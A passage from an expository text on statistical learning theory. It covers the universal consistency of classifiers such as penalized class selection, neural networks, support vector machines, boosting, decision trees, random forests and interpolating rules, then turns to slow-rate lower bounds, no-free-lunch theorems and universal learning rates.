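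The second term penalizes complexity, because a richer class can fit the sample better by chance. The method is strongly universally consistent under the same approximation condition, as long as the sum of e^(−V_j) over all j is finite, which is true whenever each V_j is larger than the one before.

The proof has two halves. With this penalty, the probability that the candidate from C_j has a true error more than ε above its penalised error is at most 8e^(−V_j) e^(−nε²/32). These probabilities have a finite sum over j, so for large n the penalised error is almost never too optimistic for any class. The other half fixes a class C_k whose best error is within ε of L*. The penalty for C_k goes to zero as n grows, so the smallest penalised error eventually falls to within about ε of L*. Together the two halves put the true error of the chosen classifier close to L*. The argument also gives a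 bound at each sample size:

E[L_n] − L* ≤ min over k of [c √(V_k log n / n) + (best error in C_k − L*)].

The rule does about as well as if the class had been picked by someone who knew the distribution, but the penalty can be much larger than necessary. In the earlier example of 1,000 stripes on [0, 1] with alternating labels, let C_j contain the classifiers that predict 1 on at most j intervals, so V_j = 2j. The correct classifier needs 500 intervals, and a classifier with j < 500 intervals has an error of about 0.5 − 0.001j. At n = 1,000,000, the penalty is 0.03 for one interval and 0.69 for 500. The rule therefore keeps a single interval and errs almost half the time, while the vote among √n neighbours errs little more than 1 percent of the time. By a rough calculation, the rule switches to all 500 intervals at about n = 1,800,000, and its error drops below 0.1 percent. Sharper inequalities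 would allow a smaller penalty and an earlier switch.

The user must also choose the sequence of classes, and Sterkenburg points out that this choice determines what counts as simple. If C_1 contained only the striped classifier, the rule would find it almost at once. Consistency holds for every sequence that satisfies the conditions, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. Whatever the sequence, some classifiers can only be approximated, because the set of all measurable classifiers is not a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension.

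Computation is a more practical obstacle. Trying every placement of the interval boundaries takes time that grows like (27/4)^n, which is infeasible beyond about twenty examples. A much faster algorithm exists for intervals, but for many classes none is known.

### Neural networks of growing size

Neural networks with one hidden layer fit this scheme. Each of the k hidden units splits the space with a hyperplane and outputs −1 on one side and 1 on the other. The network predicts 1 where a weighted sum of these outputs, plus a constant, exceeds 1/2. In 1989, Cybenko, Funahashi, and the team of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White independently proved that such sums can come as close as we like to any continuous function on a bounded region. Continuous functions can approximate any η, so the approximation error goes to zero as k grows, whatever the distribution.

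The VC dimension of a neural network with k hidden units and d inputs is proportional to kd, up to a logarithmic factor. With 100 hidden units and 10 inputs, it lies between 1,000 and about 28,000. Faragó and Lugosi used this relationship in 1993 to show that the network with the lowest error on n training examples is strongly universally consistent if k → ∞ and k log n / n → 0, as when k = √n.

The theorem is about the network with the lowest training error, which no efficient algorithm finds. Faragó and Lugosi gave an exact algorithm, but its running time is exponential in kd. Practitioners instead adjust the weights in small steps that reduce a smooth measure of error. This can end in a poor local optimum, and the theorem does not apply to the resulting network.

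Limiting the number of hidden units k is not enough for all smooth units, because some smooth, increasing, S-shaped functions give the class an infinite VC dimension with only eight hidden units. Lugosi and Zeger (1995) avoided this by also limiting the sum of the absolute output weights to some β_n and minimising the average absolute error instead of the number of mistakes. The resulting classifier is universally consistent for every S-shaped unit if k and β_n both grow without limit while kβ_n² log(kβ_n)/n goes to zero.

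### Support vector machines and boosting

The number of training errors is hard to minimise because it jumps as the classifier changes. Support vector machines and AdaBoost replace it with a convex function, which is easier to minimise. The labels are −1 and 1, and the prediction is the sign of a real-valued score f.

A support vector machine finds the score f that minimises the average of the loss max(0, 1 − Y f(X)) over the sample, plus a penalty λ‖f‖². The score is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the examples, and its norm ‖f‖ is large if it varies sharply. Using this loss instead of the error count is harmless in the limit. The expected loss is smallest at f(x) = 1 where η(x) is above 1/2 and at f(x) = −1 where η(x) is below 1/2, so the best score has the same sign as the Bayes classifier.

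Steinwart called a kernel universal if sums of this kind can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded region. The Gaussian kernel is universal. A polynomial kernel of fixed degree is not, because it produces only polynomials of that degree, which form a class of finite VC dimension. In 2002 Steinwart proved that support vector machines with a universal kernel are consistent for every distribution on such a region if λ shrinks at a suitable speed. For the Gaussian kernel, λ = n^(−β) works for any β between 0 and 1/d.

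The bandwidth of the Gaussian can stay fixed in this theorem, although a kernel vote with a fixed bandwidth is not consistent. In a vote every example has a positive weight, so a wide kernel blurs fine detail. A support vector machine can combine large positive and negative weights, so the wide bumps partly cancel and leave fine detail. λ controls how much detail the machine can fit, as the bandwidth does in a vote.

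In each round, AdaBoost adds to its score f a multiple of one simple classifier from a base class, choosing the one that most reduces the average of exp(−Y f(X)). Bartlett and Traskin proved in 2007 that AdaBoost is universally consistent if it stops after n^(1−ε) rounds, for some ε between 0 and 1. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 4,000 rounds. Stopping early limits the complexity of the sum, much as the penalty does in structural risk minimization. The theorem requires the base class to have finite VC dimension and its weighted sums to be rich enough to reach the lowest possible exponential loss.

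The richness condition excludes the popular decision stump, which cuts one coordinate at one threshold. Suppose X is uniform on a square divided into four equal quarters, with label 1 in two opposite quarters and label −1 in the other two. A sum of stumps has the form u(x_1) + v(x_2). Let p and q be its scores in the quarters labelled 1, and r and s its scores in the quarters labelled −1. The additive form implies p + q = r + s, so the exponents in the exponential loss, −p, −q, r and s, add up to zero. The average loss is therefore at least 1, which f = 0 achieves. With unlimited data, AdaBoost with stumps would never leave its starting point, and its error would stay at 1/2. A tree with two cuts can single out one quarter, and sums of such trees represent the pattern exactly.

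### Trees that grow greedily

The most natural way to grow a decision tree, a greedy algorithm, also fails on this checkerboard. A tree divides the space into rectangles with cuts perpendicular to the axes and takes a majority vote in each. The greedy algorithm repeatedly makes whichever cut reduces the error most.

Devroye and colleagues construct a distribution on which this fails. The input X is uniform on the square [0, 1]² with a small probability ε, and otherwise uniform on [1, 2]², where the labels form a two-by-two checkerboard. On [0, 1]², the labels alternate across infinitely many vertical stripes of widths 1/4, 3/8, 3/16, 3/32 and so on. The label is a function of the input, so L* = 0.

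Suppose that the algorithm knows the true distribution and can compute the error of every cut exactly. Before any cut the error is 1/2. A cut through the checkerboard gains nothing, because both classes remain equally common on each side of it. A cut that slices off the leftmost stripe reduces the error by ε/4, and the next one reduces it by ε/8. There is always another stripe to remove, so the algorithm never touches the checkerboard. After k cuts the error is

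ε/2^(k+1) + (1 − ε)/2.

For ε = 0.1 the sequence is 0.5, 0.475, 0.4625 and so on, converging to 0.45. Yet three cuts inside the checkerboard, one down the middle and one across each half, would classify it perfectly.

Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Consistency and nonparametric algorithms*, calls an algorithm nonparametric if its approximation error vanishes as the sample grows. Greedy trees are nonparametric in this sense, since some tree comes close to the Bayes classifier on any distribution. They are not universally consistent, however, because the greedy search can choose the wrong tree no matter how much data it has. A greedy tree is consistent if the diameter of every leaf shrinks to zero while the number of examples in each leaf goes to infinity.

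The standard measures of impurity don't solve the problem. CART, the tree program of Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone, can use the Gini index, which for a leaf with N_0 zeros and N_1 ones is proportional to N_0 N_1/(N_0 + N_1). For a leaf with 100 of each, this value is 50. Cutting the leaf into two with 50 of each gives 25 + 25 = 50, which is no improvement. Devroye and colleagues propose dropping the denominator. The same cut then lowers the sum of N_0 N_1 over the leaves from 10,000 to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000, so dividing a large mixed leaf counts as an improvement even when both sides keep the same mix. They prove that this rule is strongly consistent for a single input with no repeated values if the algorithm stops once the best improvement falls below a threshold Δ_n, where Δ_n/n → ∞ and Δ_n/n² → 0.

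Changing the shape of the cuts also works. If each step can cut any rectangle out of an existing cell, the algorithm can isolate one quarter of the checkerboard and reduce the error immediately. This greedy rule is strongly consistent in any dimension if no coordinate takes any single value with positive probability and the number of steps k goes to infinity more slowly than the cube root of n/log n. The tree with the lowest training error among all trees with k cuts is consistent for every distribution if k → ∞ and k log n / n → 0, but finding that tree usually takes far too much computation.

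Greedy trees remain popular even though they are not universally consistent. Cesa-Bianchi notes that an inconsistent algorithm can have lower error than a consistent one up to some sample size, so it may be the better choice in practice.

### Random forests

A random forest takes a majority vote over many randomised trees. Biau, Devroye and Lugosi proved in 2008 that voting preserves consistency. A wrong prediction at a point x adds |2η(x) − 1| in excess error. If the forest's vote is wrong at x, at least half of its trees are wrong there too, so the forest's excess error is at most twice the average excess error of its trees. Therefore, if the trees are consistent, the forest is consistent with any number of trees.

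They applied this to purely random forests, whose trees ignore the data when making cuts. At each of k steps, the algorithm picks a leaf, a coordinate and a position at random. These forests are consistent for every distribution on the unit cube if k → ∞ and k/n → 0, the same two requirements as for nearest neighbours.

Voting can also make an inconsistent rule consistent. The single-nearest-neighbour rule is inconsistent when labels are noisy. But if each voter applies the rule to its own random subsample, the average over all such voters is universally consistent, provided the subsample size grows without limit while its fraction of the data shrinks to zero. The nearest example varies from one subsample to another, so the average spreads its weight over many nearby examples in the full data.

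The forests used in practice choose their cuts greedily. Biau, Devroye and Lugosi extended the checkerboard example to cover them. X is uniform on three squares along a diagonal. The labels form vertical stripes in one square, horizontal stripes in another and a checkerboard in the one between. Whichever coordinate the algorithm may cut next, cutting one of the striped squares offers a gain, so no tree ever cuts the checkerboard. The checkerboard has probability 1/3 and the trees misclassify half of it, so the forest's error is at least 1/6 although L* = 0. Scornet, Biau and Vert proved a consistency result in 2015 for forests grown by the CART criterion, assuming that the regression function is a sum of continuous functions of one coordinate each, which rules out a checkerboard.

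### Rules that fit noisy labels exactly

All the methods so far limit how closely they fit the sample, by averaging, penalising or stopping early. One might think that a rule which reproduces every noisy training label cannot be consistent. The Hilbert kernel estimate shows that it can. It is a weighted average with weights proportional to

1/‖x − X_i‖^d,

where d is the dimension. As x approaches an example, that example's weight grows without limit, so the estimate passes through every label. *The Hilbert kernel regression estimate*, a 1998 paper by Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak, proved that it converges to η when the labels are bounded and X has a density. *Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel* (2022) extends the result to curved spaces such as the sphere, where the estimate is equivalent to a weighted ensemble of rules that partition the space at random.

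We can see why it works by ranking the examples by their distance from x. The ball that reaches to the i-th nearest example has a probability of about i/n, and its volume is proportional to the distance raised to the power d. So the i-th nearest example has a weight roughly proportional to 1/i in any dimension. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is about log n, which has two consequences:

- The nearest example's share of the weight is about 1/log n, which goes to zero.
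- The examples beyond any fixed distance have ranks between some cn and n. Their share is about log(1/c)/log n, which also goes to zero.

These are Stone's conditions (iii) and (ii), but the weights converge only at a logarithmic rate. At n = 1,000,000, the nearest example still has about 7 percent of the weight.

The exponent must be exactly d. With a larger exponent a, the ith nearest example gets weight proportional to 1/i^(a/d). These weights have a finite sum, so the nearest example keeps a fixed share of the total as the sample grows, and its noise never averages out. With a smaller exponent, distant examples keep a fixed share and bias the estimate. The theorem needs a density for the same reason. If points in the plane all lie on one line, the estimate uses the exponent 2 when the correct exponent is 1, and the nearest example keeps about 61 percent of the weight.

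The fit to the noise consists of narrow spikes around the examples. By a rough calculation, the total probability of the region where one example outweighs all the others is about 1/log n. Other interpolating rules have spikes that do not become narrow enough. A common one picks the function with the smallest norm ‖f‖ among all those that fit the data exactly, which is the limit of a penalised kernel fit as the penalty goes to zero. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) shows that the expected squared error of such rules does not go to zero when the dimension is fixed.

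In one dimension with the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − z|), when the examples are dense, the smallest-norm function that fits the labels exactly is nearly a straight line between neighbouring examples. At a fraction u of the way from one example to the next, its noise has variance (u² + (1 − u)²)σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in a label. Averaged over u, this is two thirds of σ², however many examples there are. For labels 0 and 1, the plug-in classifier predicts the label of the closer example, so it is the single-nearest-neighbour rule. If η is 0.9 everywhere, its error converges to 0.18 rather than the optimal 0.1.

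Rakhlin and Zhai proved in 2019 that interpolation with the Laplace kernel is inconsistent in every odd dimension, and Buchholz extended this in 2022 to all fixed dimensions and a wider family of kernels. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) adds evidence that the penalty has to be tuned. With a well-chosen penalty, the same kernels reach the best possible rates for smooth regression functions.

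*On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate* (Drews and Kohler, 2022) cites a 2021 result of Kohler and Krzyżak that the error of any interpolating estimate fails to converge to zero for general distributions of the inputs. This can be true only if the distribution may change with the sample size n. For example, let X take n equally likely values, with η = 0.9 at each. About 37 percent of the values appear exactly once in the sample. At those values an interpolating rule copies the only label, which is 0 in a tenth of cases, and each such copy raises the error there from 0.1 to 0.9. The excess error from these values alone is about 0.37 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.03 at every n.

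For a fixed distribution, this penalty disappears. Any universally consistent classifier can be changed to predict, at each training input, the majority label seen there. Inputs with positive probability recur until their majority label is the right one, and all the other training inputs together have probability zero. The changed classifier fits the sample as closely as any function can and is still universally consistent. So an exact fit does not by itself rule out consistency, which depends on what the function does between the examples.

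### Networks trained by gradient descent

Modern neural networks often have far more weights than examples, and they are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights by taking small steps in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Drews and Kohler prove universal consistency for one such procedure. Their network is a weighted sum of K small networks that run side by side, each with L layers and at least 2d units in every layer but the last. The output weights start at zero, and the other weights start at random values in prescribed ranges. Gradient descent then minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on the output weights. With a suitable step size and number of steps, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the regression function goes to zero as the sample grows, for every distribution whose labels have a finite mean square.

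The proof depends on a huge number of small networks. Since their inner weights are random, a few of them almost certainly compute something useful by chance. Gradient descent takes such small steps, and so few of them, that the inner weights hardly move, but the output weights change enough to pick out the useful networks. Drews and Kohler call this "representation guessing", as opposed to representation learning. The limits on the starting weights and on the length of training control the complexity, and the penalty only makes gradient descent easier to analyse.

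*Analysis of the expected L2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) removes the penalty when inputs are bounded, but requires an even larger K.

These conditions are far from ordinary practice. K, the number of small networks, must grow faster than n^r log n, where r is the number of units per layer. With 10 inputs, r is at least 20, so for n = 1,000 this threshold is above 10^60. Even in the smallest case, with one input, r = 2 and L = 2, the threshold at n = 100 is about 46,000 small networks, with half a million weights in total. The prescribed step size would then be about 10^−27, and training would take roughly 10^27 steps. These figures are only illustrations, because the theorem describes a limit.

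Other work studies networks that are both wide and deep. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler study classification in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (2022). *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) covers networks with ReLU units, a common choice in practice, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

Practitioners train networks with much larger steps than Drews and Kohler prescribe, and the inner weights can change substantially as the networks learn features from the data. The two gradient-descent theorems do not cover this training, because their proofs require the inner weights to stay close to their initial values.

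## Why can no universally consistent rule promise a rate?

The consistency theorems above give no speed of convergence, and a better proof could not add one. Two classical lower bounds rule out both a uniform guarantee and the weaker guarantee of a universal rate. A universal rate is a fixed speed, such as 1/n or 1/log n, that holds on every distribution up to a constant that may depend on the distribution.

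### A bad distribution for every sample size

Let X be uniform on 1, 2, …, K, and let a separate fair coin toss fix the label of each value. The label is then a function of the input, so L* = 0. In the similar example in the opening section, all labels were 1, so a rule that predicted 1 for new values would have been perfect. With coin-flip labels, the labels of observed values give no information about the labels of new ones.

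Take any rule and any n. With probability (1 − 1/K)^n, the new input differs from all n examples. Its label is then a coin flip that had no influence on the sample, so the prediction is wrong with probability 1/2, whatever it is. Averaged over the coin flips, the expected error is therefore at least

(1/2)(1 − 1/K)^n.

An average cannot exceed its largest value, so at least one labelling gives the rule an error this high. The bound approaches 1/2 as K grows. Since (1 − 1/K)^n is at least 1 − n/K, setting K = 50n makes the bound at least 0.49. For example, if X can take five billion values, the rule's error after a hundred million examples is still at least 0.49 for some labelling.

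Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, uses the same argument to show that the failure occurs on a sizeable share of samples. With K = 2n, at least half of the values are missing from the sample, so some labelling has an expected error of at least 1/4. Since the error never exceeds 1, it must be above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 for that labelling.

The bad labellings are also common. With K = 100,000 and n = 1,000, at least 99,000 values are missing from the sample. If the labels are chosen by fair coin tosses, each prediction on a missing value is wrong with probability 1/2, independently of the others. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that fewer than 49 percent of these predictions are wrong is below 10^−8. Almost every labelling of 100,000 points lacks any pattern that 1,000 examples could reveal. Random predictions don't help, and *Lower Bounds in Pattern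 Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) notes that its lower bounds also hold for randomised rules.

The bound takes these values for different K and n:

| K | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.495 | 0.184 | 0.00002 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.452 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 |

A rule that memorises the labels and guesses on new values has exactly these average errors. Each row of the table has a fixed K, and the error along it goes to zero as n grows. Universal consistency concerns this kind of limit, with the distribution held fixed. For K = 100,000 the bound is 0.495 at a thousand examples and 0.00002 at a million, so on average the memorising rule does little better than guessing at the smaller size and makes almost no errors at the larger one. To keep the error at 0.495, K must grow with n, as it does on the diagonal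 of the table. The bad distribution therefore changes with n, and the bound does not contradict Stone's theorem.

A uniform guarantee would need a single bound that holds for every K at a given n, and the only such bound is the trivial 1/2. A user can still measure a trained classifier's error on fresh examples, but nobody can give a nontrivial bound on it in advance that holds for all distributions.

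### Restrictions that do not help

The argument also works when X is uniform on [0, 1], with K equal stripes in place of the separate points and a coin toss for the label of each stripe. The bound is the same, because a new input has probability (1 − 1/K)^n of falling in a stripe without examples. So even full knowledge of the input distribution does not help. *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* derives the bound for every infinite input space.

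Assuming that η is smooth does not guarantee a rate either. An infinitely differentiable η can still rise from 0 to 1 within an arbitrarily thin strip at the border between two stripes. This makes L* positive, but as small as we like.

The same calculation applies even if the inputs with label 1 must form a convex region in the plane. A polygon with K sides inscribed in a circle leaves a thin cap between each side and the circle, and the polygon together with any selection of the caps is convex. We can therefore make X equally likely to fall in each cap and flip a coin for each cap to decide whether it belongs to the region.

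### What the finite-sample bound leaves open

On each of these distributions, the memorising rule has an expected error of at most (1 − 1/K)^n, which shrinks exponentially in n for fixed K. As Antos and Lugosi point out, a worst-case lower bound does not show how fast the error falls on a single distribution. It is compatible with a rule whose excess error is at most c/n on every distribution, where c depends on the distribution.

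Such a universal rate would be useful because users who didn't know c would still know that ten times the data eventually cuts the bound to a tenth. Ruling out such a rate requires a single distribution that is bad at all sample sizes.

### A distribution that stays slow

The slow-rate theorem provides one. Take any rule and any sequence a_1 ≥ a_2 ≥ a_3 ≥ … that tends to zero, with a_1 at most 1/16. There is a distribution with L* = 0 on which

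E[L_n] ≥ a_n for every n.

In the construction, X is a positive integer and coin flips again decide the labels, but the integers now have unequal probabilities. One distribution can then combine ever larger sets of integers, so a sample of any size misses some of them.

A simplified version divides the integers into groups. X falls in group k with probability 1/2^k, and group k consists of 10^(2^k) equally likely integers, so there are 100 integers in group 1, 10,000 in group 2, 10^8 in group 3 and 10^16 in group 4. A million examples include almost every integer in groups 1 and 2 but hardly any from the later groups. The later groups have a total probability of 1/4, and a rule errs on half of that on average, so the error is about 0.125. With 10^12 examples, almost every integer in group 3 has appeared too, and the error drops to about 0.06.

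| n | Average error of the memorising rule |
|---|---|
| 10^3 | 0.25 |
| 10^6 | 0.125 |
| 10^12 | 0.063 |
| 10^24 | 0.031 |

The error halves each time the sample size n is squared, so it falls roughly like 1/log n, and no rule does better on average over the labellings. With larger groups the error falls even more slowly, and the groups can be arbitrarily large.

This calculation averages over the labellings separately at each n, so it leaves open the possibility that each sample size has its own bad labelling. The full proof shows that one labelling is bad at all sample sizes. Order the integers so that their probabilities satisfy p_1 ≥ p_2 ≥ p_3 ≥ …, and let T_n = p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … be the total probability beyond the first n. The proof requires

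T_n ≥ 8a_n and T_n ≥ 32n p_(n+1).

A sample of n examples contains at most n different integers, so the missing ones have a total probability of at least T_n. The rule errs on half of that probability on average, so the condition T_n ≥ 8a_n makes its average error at least 4a_n. The condition T_n ≥ 32n p_(n+1) spreads T_n over at least 32n integers, so a few lucky guesses cannot bring the error far below its average.

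Chernoff's method turns this into a bound. Let B_i be 1 if the prediction at a missing integer i is wrong and 0 otherwise, which makes the B_i independent coin flips. The error is smallest when the sample happens to contain exactly the integers 1 to n. Markov's inequality then gives, for every s > 0,

P(L_n < 2a_n) ≤ exp(2s a_n − s T_n/2 + s² p_(n+1) T_n/4).

With the best choice of s, the exponent is −(T_n − 4a_n)²/(4 p_(n+1) T_n). Since 4a_n is at most T_n/2, the exponent is at most −T_n/(16 p_(n+1)), which is at most −2n. So the error falls below 2a_n with probability at most e^(−2n).

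These probabilities add up to 1/(e² − 1) over all n, or about 0.157. So with probability at least 0.84 over the labels and the data, the error is at least 2a_n for all n simultaneously. For some fixed labelling, this must hold with probability at least 0.84 over the data alone, and then E[L_n] ≥ 0.84 × 2a_n > a_n for every n.

Suitable probabilities p_i exist for every sequence. One construction divides the positive integers into consecutive blocks, gives block k a total probability of 1/2^k, and makes p_i proportional to 1/i within each block. Block k must not start before a_n has fallen to 1/2^(k+3). Since block 1 starts at n = 1, a_1 can be at most 1/16. The sum of 1/i over each block must be at least 32 and must not decrease from one block to the next. For any n in block k, the later blocks alone then give T_n ≥ 1/2^k, which is enough for both conditions. The first block contains about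 44 trillion integers or more, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … needs that many terms to reach 32. The constants in the proof are crude, but they are the same for every rule.

The theorem rules out universal rates. Suppose a rule had excess error at most c/(log log log n) on every distribution, with c depending on the distribution. Applying the theorem to a sequence that shrinks like 1/√(log log log n) gives a distribution on which the ratio of the rule's excess error to 1/(log log log n) grows without limit, so no constant c is large enough. The same argument rules out any other proposed rate.

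As before, X can be uniform on [0, 1], with intervals of lengths p_1, p_2, p_3, … in place of the integers. So a rate requires an assumption about η. Even restricting the function class may not be enough, since Bousquet and colleagues show that some classes force arbitrarily slow rates.

### "For all n" and "infinitely often"

Cover showed in 1968 that for sequences such as a_n = n^(−δ), however small δ > 0 is, some distribution makes the error exceed L* + a_n for infinitely many n. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, extended this to every sequence that tends to zero and to any prescribed Bayes risk strictly between 0 and 1/2. The distribution does not depend on n. In the version Devroye and Lugosi quote, the error is at least the smaller of L* + a_n and 1/2 for infinitely many n. The bound cannot exceed 1/2, because a rule that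 tosses a coin has an error of 1/2 on every distribution.

The theorem in the previous subsection dates from 1996 and holds for every n, with a Bayes risk of zero. The 1982 result does not rule out a rule that does badly only at n = 10, 10^10, 10^100 and so on, and is nearly perfect in between. Such a rule would be good enough for almost any practical purpose. The 1996 theorem shows that for every rule there is a distribution on which the rule's slowness is not confined to rare sample sizes.

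The stronger form extends to noisy labels. Start from the noiseless problem and flip each label independently with probability q, where 0 < q < 1/2. The Bayes classifier stays the same and its risk becomes q. A classifier that disagrees with it on a fraction D of new inputs has error

q + (1 − 2q)D.

Adding this noise to clean labels and then running the rule gives a (randomised) rule for the noiseless problem. If a_1 is at most (1 − 2q)/16, then by the slow-rate theorem some labelling makes the expected value of D at least a_n/(1 − 2q) for every n, so the expected error is at least q + a_n. With q = 0.2, for example, a_1 can be at most 0.0375.

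### There is no best consistent rule

The slow-rate theorem also implies that no universally consistent rule is at least as good as all others on every distribution. For any rule, there is a labelling of the positive integers on which it is slow. A new rule can predict according to this labelling as long as every example so far is a positive integer with the matching label. From the first exception on, it uses a nearest-neighbour vote with k = √n.

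On the slow distribution, the new rule has zero error at every sample size, while the old one has error at least a_n > 0. On any other distribution, either exceptions have probability zero and the built-in labelling is correct, or an exception eventually occurs with probability one and the rule is Stone's from then on. The new rule is therefore universally consistent.

The same trick works for any guess about the world, since a rule can use the guess until the data contradict it. A wrong guess does not increase the rule's error in the limit, but it can make the error much larger at a finite sample size. The theorems of this section give no reason to prefer one guess to another.

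### The no-free-lunch theorems

A better-known family of negative results leads to the stronger conclusion that all learning rules are equally good. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two rules A and B there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets on which A does better as targets on which B does better. This holds even if A is cross-validation, which tries several methods on held-out data and keeps the one with the lowest error, and B is "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one with the highest.

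*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a sample covers six kinds. There are four ways to label the other two. Whatever a rule predicts for them, it is right on both under one labelling, on exactly one under two, and on neither under the last. Averaged over the four labellings, its error on the two unseen kinds is 1/2.

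The general theorem has three ingredients:

- The set of inputs is finite or countable.
- Only inputs that are absent from the sample count towards the error, which Wolpert calls off-training-set error.
- The average gives equal weight to all targets. If labels may be noisy, this means that each η(x) is uniform on [0, 1], independently of the others.

The conclusion is that every rule has an average off-training-set error of exactly 1/2, at every sample size that leaves some input unseen.

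Wolpert's theorem weights all labellings equally, which is the same as labelling each input by a fair coin flip. The finite-sample bound uses the same averaging step, but it also multiplies the 1/2 by the probability that the new input is absent from the sample. This factor matters most when the sample covers nearly everything. Suppose K = 100,000 and n = 1,000,000, and one rule memorises the labels while another predicts the opposite of every label it has stored. Both have an average error of 1/2 on unseen inputs. But those inputs have a total probability of only about 0.00005, so the ordinary error is about 0.00002 for the memorising rule and 0.99998 for the other. Universal consistency concerns the ordinary error on a fixed distribution. That error can go to zero while the off-training-set average stays at 1/2, because the unseen inputs make up an ever smaller share of the probability.

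Wolpert considers off-training-set error the more natural measure because it gives a rule no credit for memorizing its training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that when labels are noisy, there is still something to learn about inputs in the training set.

But repeated inputs cannot be the whole explanation. If X has a density, no input ever appears twice, so the two kinds of error are equal. They can also be nearly equal when X has finitely many possible values. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, the two expected errors differ by less than about one in a million.

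In the example of stripes on [0, 1] with coin-flip labels, if there are 10^8 stripes and 1,000 examples, the probability that two examples share a stripe is only about 0.005. If none do, the labels are distributed exactly as if η = 1/2 everywhere, in which case L* = 1/2 and no rule can do better than random guessing. For any fixed number of stripes, a larger sample eventually puts many examples into each stripe, and the nearest-neighbour vote succeeds. A separate coin flip for every point of the interval would make learning impossible at any sample size, but the result would not be a measurable function, so no distribution of (X, Y) corresponds to it.

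No other choice of weights can produce a no-free-lunch theorem that contradicts universal consistency. The excess error of a universally consistent rule is at most 1 and tends to zero on every distribution, so its average over distributions under any fixed set of weights also tends to zero.

Wolpert's theorem also has to be compatible with the guarantees for function classes. For a finite class F and any distribution, the classifier with the lowest training error has an expected error within √(log |F| / (2n)) of the best in F. By the same argument, the classifier with the highest training error has an expected error within the same distance of the worst. Under Wolpert's average, both procedures have an error of 1/2 on new inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the apparent conflict by showing that the best and worst members of F also have errors close to 1/2 under this average. With 1,000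 classifiers, 10,000 examples and hardly any repeated inputs, both errors are expected to lie within about 0.02 of 1/2, so it makes little difference how a procedure chooses from F.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think equal weights amount to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert should justify this assumption. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) uses equal weights to compare rules, not to describe the world, and concludes that preferring cross-validation requires an assumption about which problems occur. The equivalence between rules also depends on how one counts errors. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert found that it fails for squared error. For example, if labels are fair coin flips, always predicting 1/2 has an average squared error of 0.25, while always predicting 0 has an average of 0.5.

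Without the equal weights, we can still make the weaker claim that every rule that takes only data as input does badly on some distribution where another rule does well. The coin-flip labellings prove this, because for each labelling there is a rule that has it built in. At any given sample size, the claim also applies to universally consistent rules, although their error on each such distribution goes to zero as the sample grows.

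## How much faster can learning be when a function class is assumed?

The slow-rate theorem applies to rules that must handle every distribution. Ruling out some distributions in advance makes a rate possible. This is usually done by choosing a class C of classifiers and assuming realizability, which means that classifiers in C can come arbitrarily close to zero error. The agnostic case drops this assumption and compares the rule with the best classifier in C instead of the Bayes classifier. The speed depends on C and on whether one bound must hold for all distributions at once.

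### Uniform rates

The VC dimension V of the class C determines the uniform rates. If V is finite, the best achievable worst-case error over all realizable distributions is of order V/n. In the agnostic case, the worst-case excess over the best error in C is of order n^(−1/2) (Hanneke and Moran, 2026, *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*). If V is infinite, no rule's worst-case excess goes to zero.

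The last claim follows from the coin-flip argument of the previous section. A class with infinite V can label some set of 50n points in every possible way, so the bad labelling in that argument is realizable.

Coin flips also show why no rule can improve on the rate V/n by more than a constant factor. Suppose C can label V points in every way, and a coin flip sets each label. V − 1 of the points have probability 1/n each, and the last point has the rest. Each rare point is missing from the sample with probability about 1/e, and a rule can then only guess its label. The average error is therefore at least about 0.18(V − 1)/n, which is 0.0018 for V = 11 and n = 1,000.

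Noise slows learning because the learner needs more than one label at a point to estimate which label is likelier there. Suppose the label at x is 1 with probability either 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ. Any procedure that sees fewer than 1/(8γ²) labels picks the less likely label with probability above 0.045. For γ = 0.01, that threshold is 1,250 labels. A wrong pick adds 2γ to the error, so with n labels, setting γ just below 1/√(8n) gives an excess error of order 1/√n.

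### Three universal rates

For a fixed distribution, the expected error can fall exponentially as n grows. One example is the class of thresholds on the natural numbers, where each classifier predicts 1 from some number t upwards and 0 below it. The VC dimension is 1, so the uniform rate is 1/n. A simple rule predicts 1 for every number at or above the smallest one it has seen with label 1, and 0 everywhere else. Let p be the probability of the smallest value that X can take with label 1. The rule errs only if that value is missing from the sample, so its expected error is at most (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.00004.

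The error falls exponentially on every realizable distribution, but the uniform rate is still only 1/n because the worst distribution changes with the sample size. At sample size n, the worst distribution has p close to 1/n.

Bousquet and colleagues call a class learnable at rate R if a single rule satisfies E[L_n] ≤ A·R(an) for every n and every realizable distribution, where the positive constants A and a may depend on the distribution. They prove that every class with at least three functions belongs to exactly one of three groups:

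- The best rate is exponential, e^(−n).
- The best rate is linear, 1/n.
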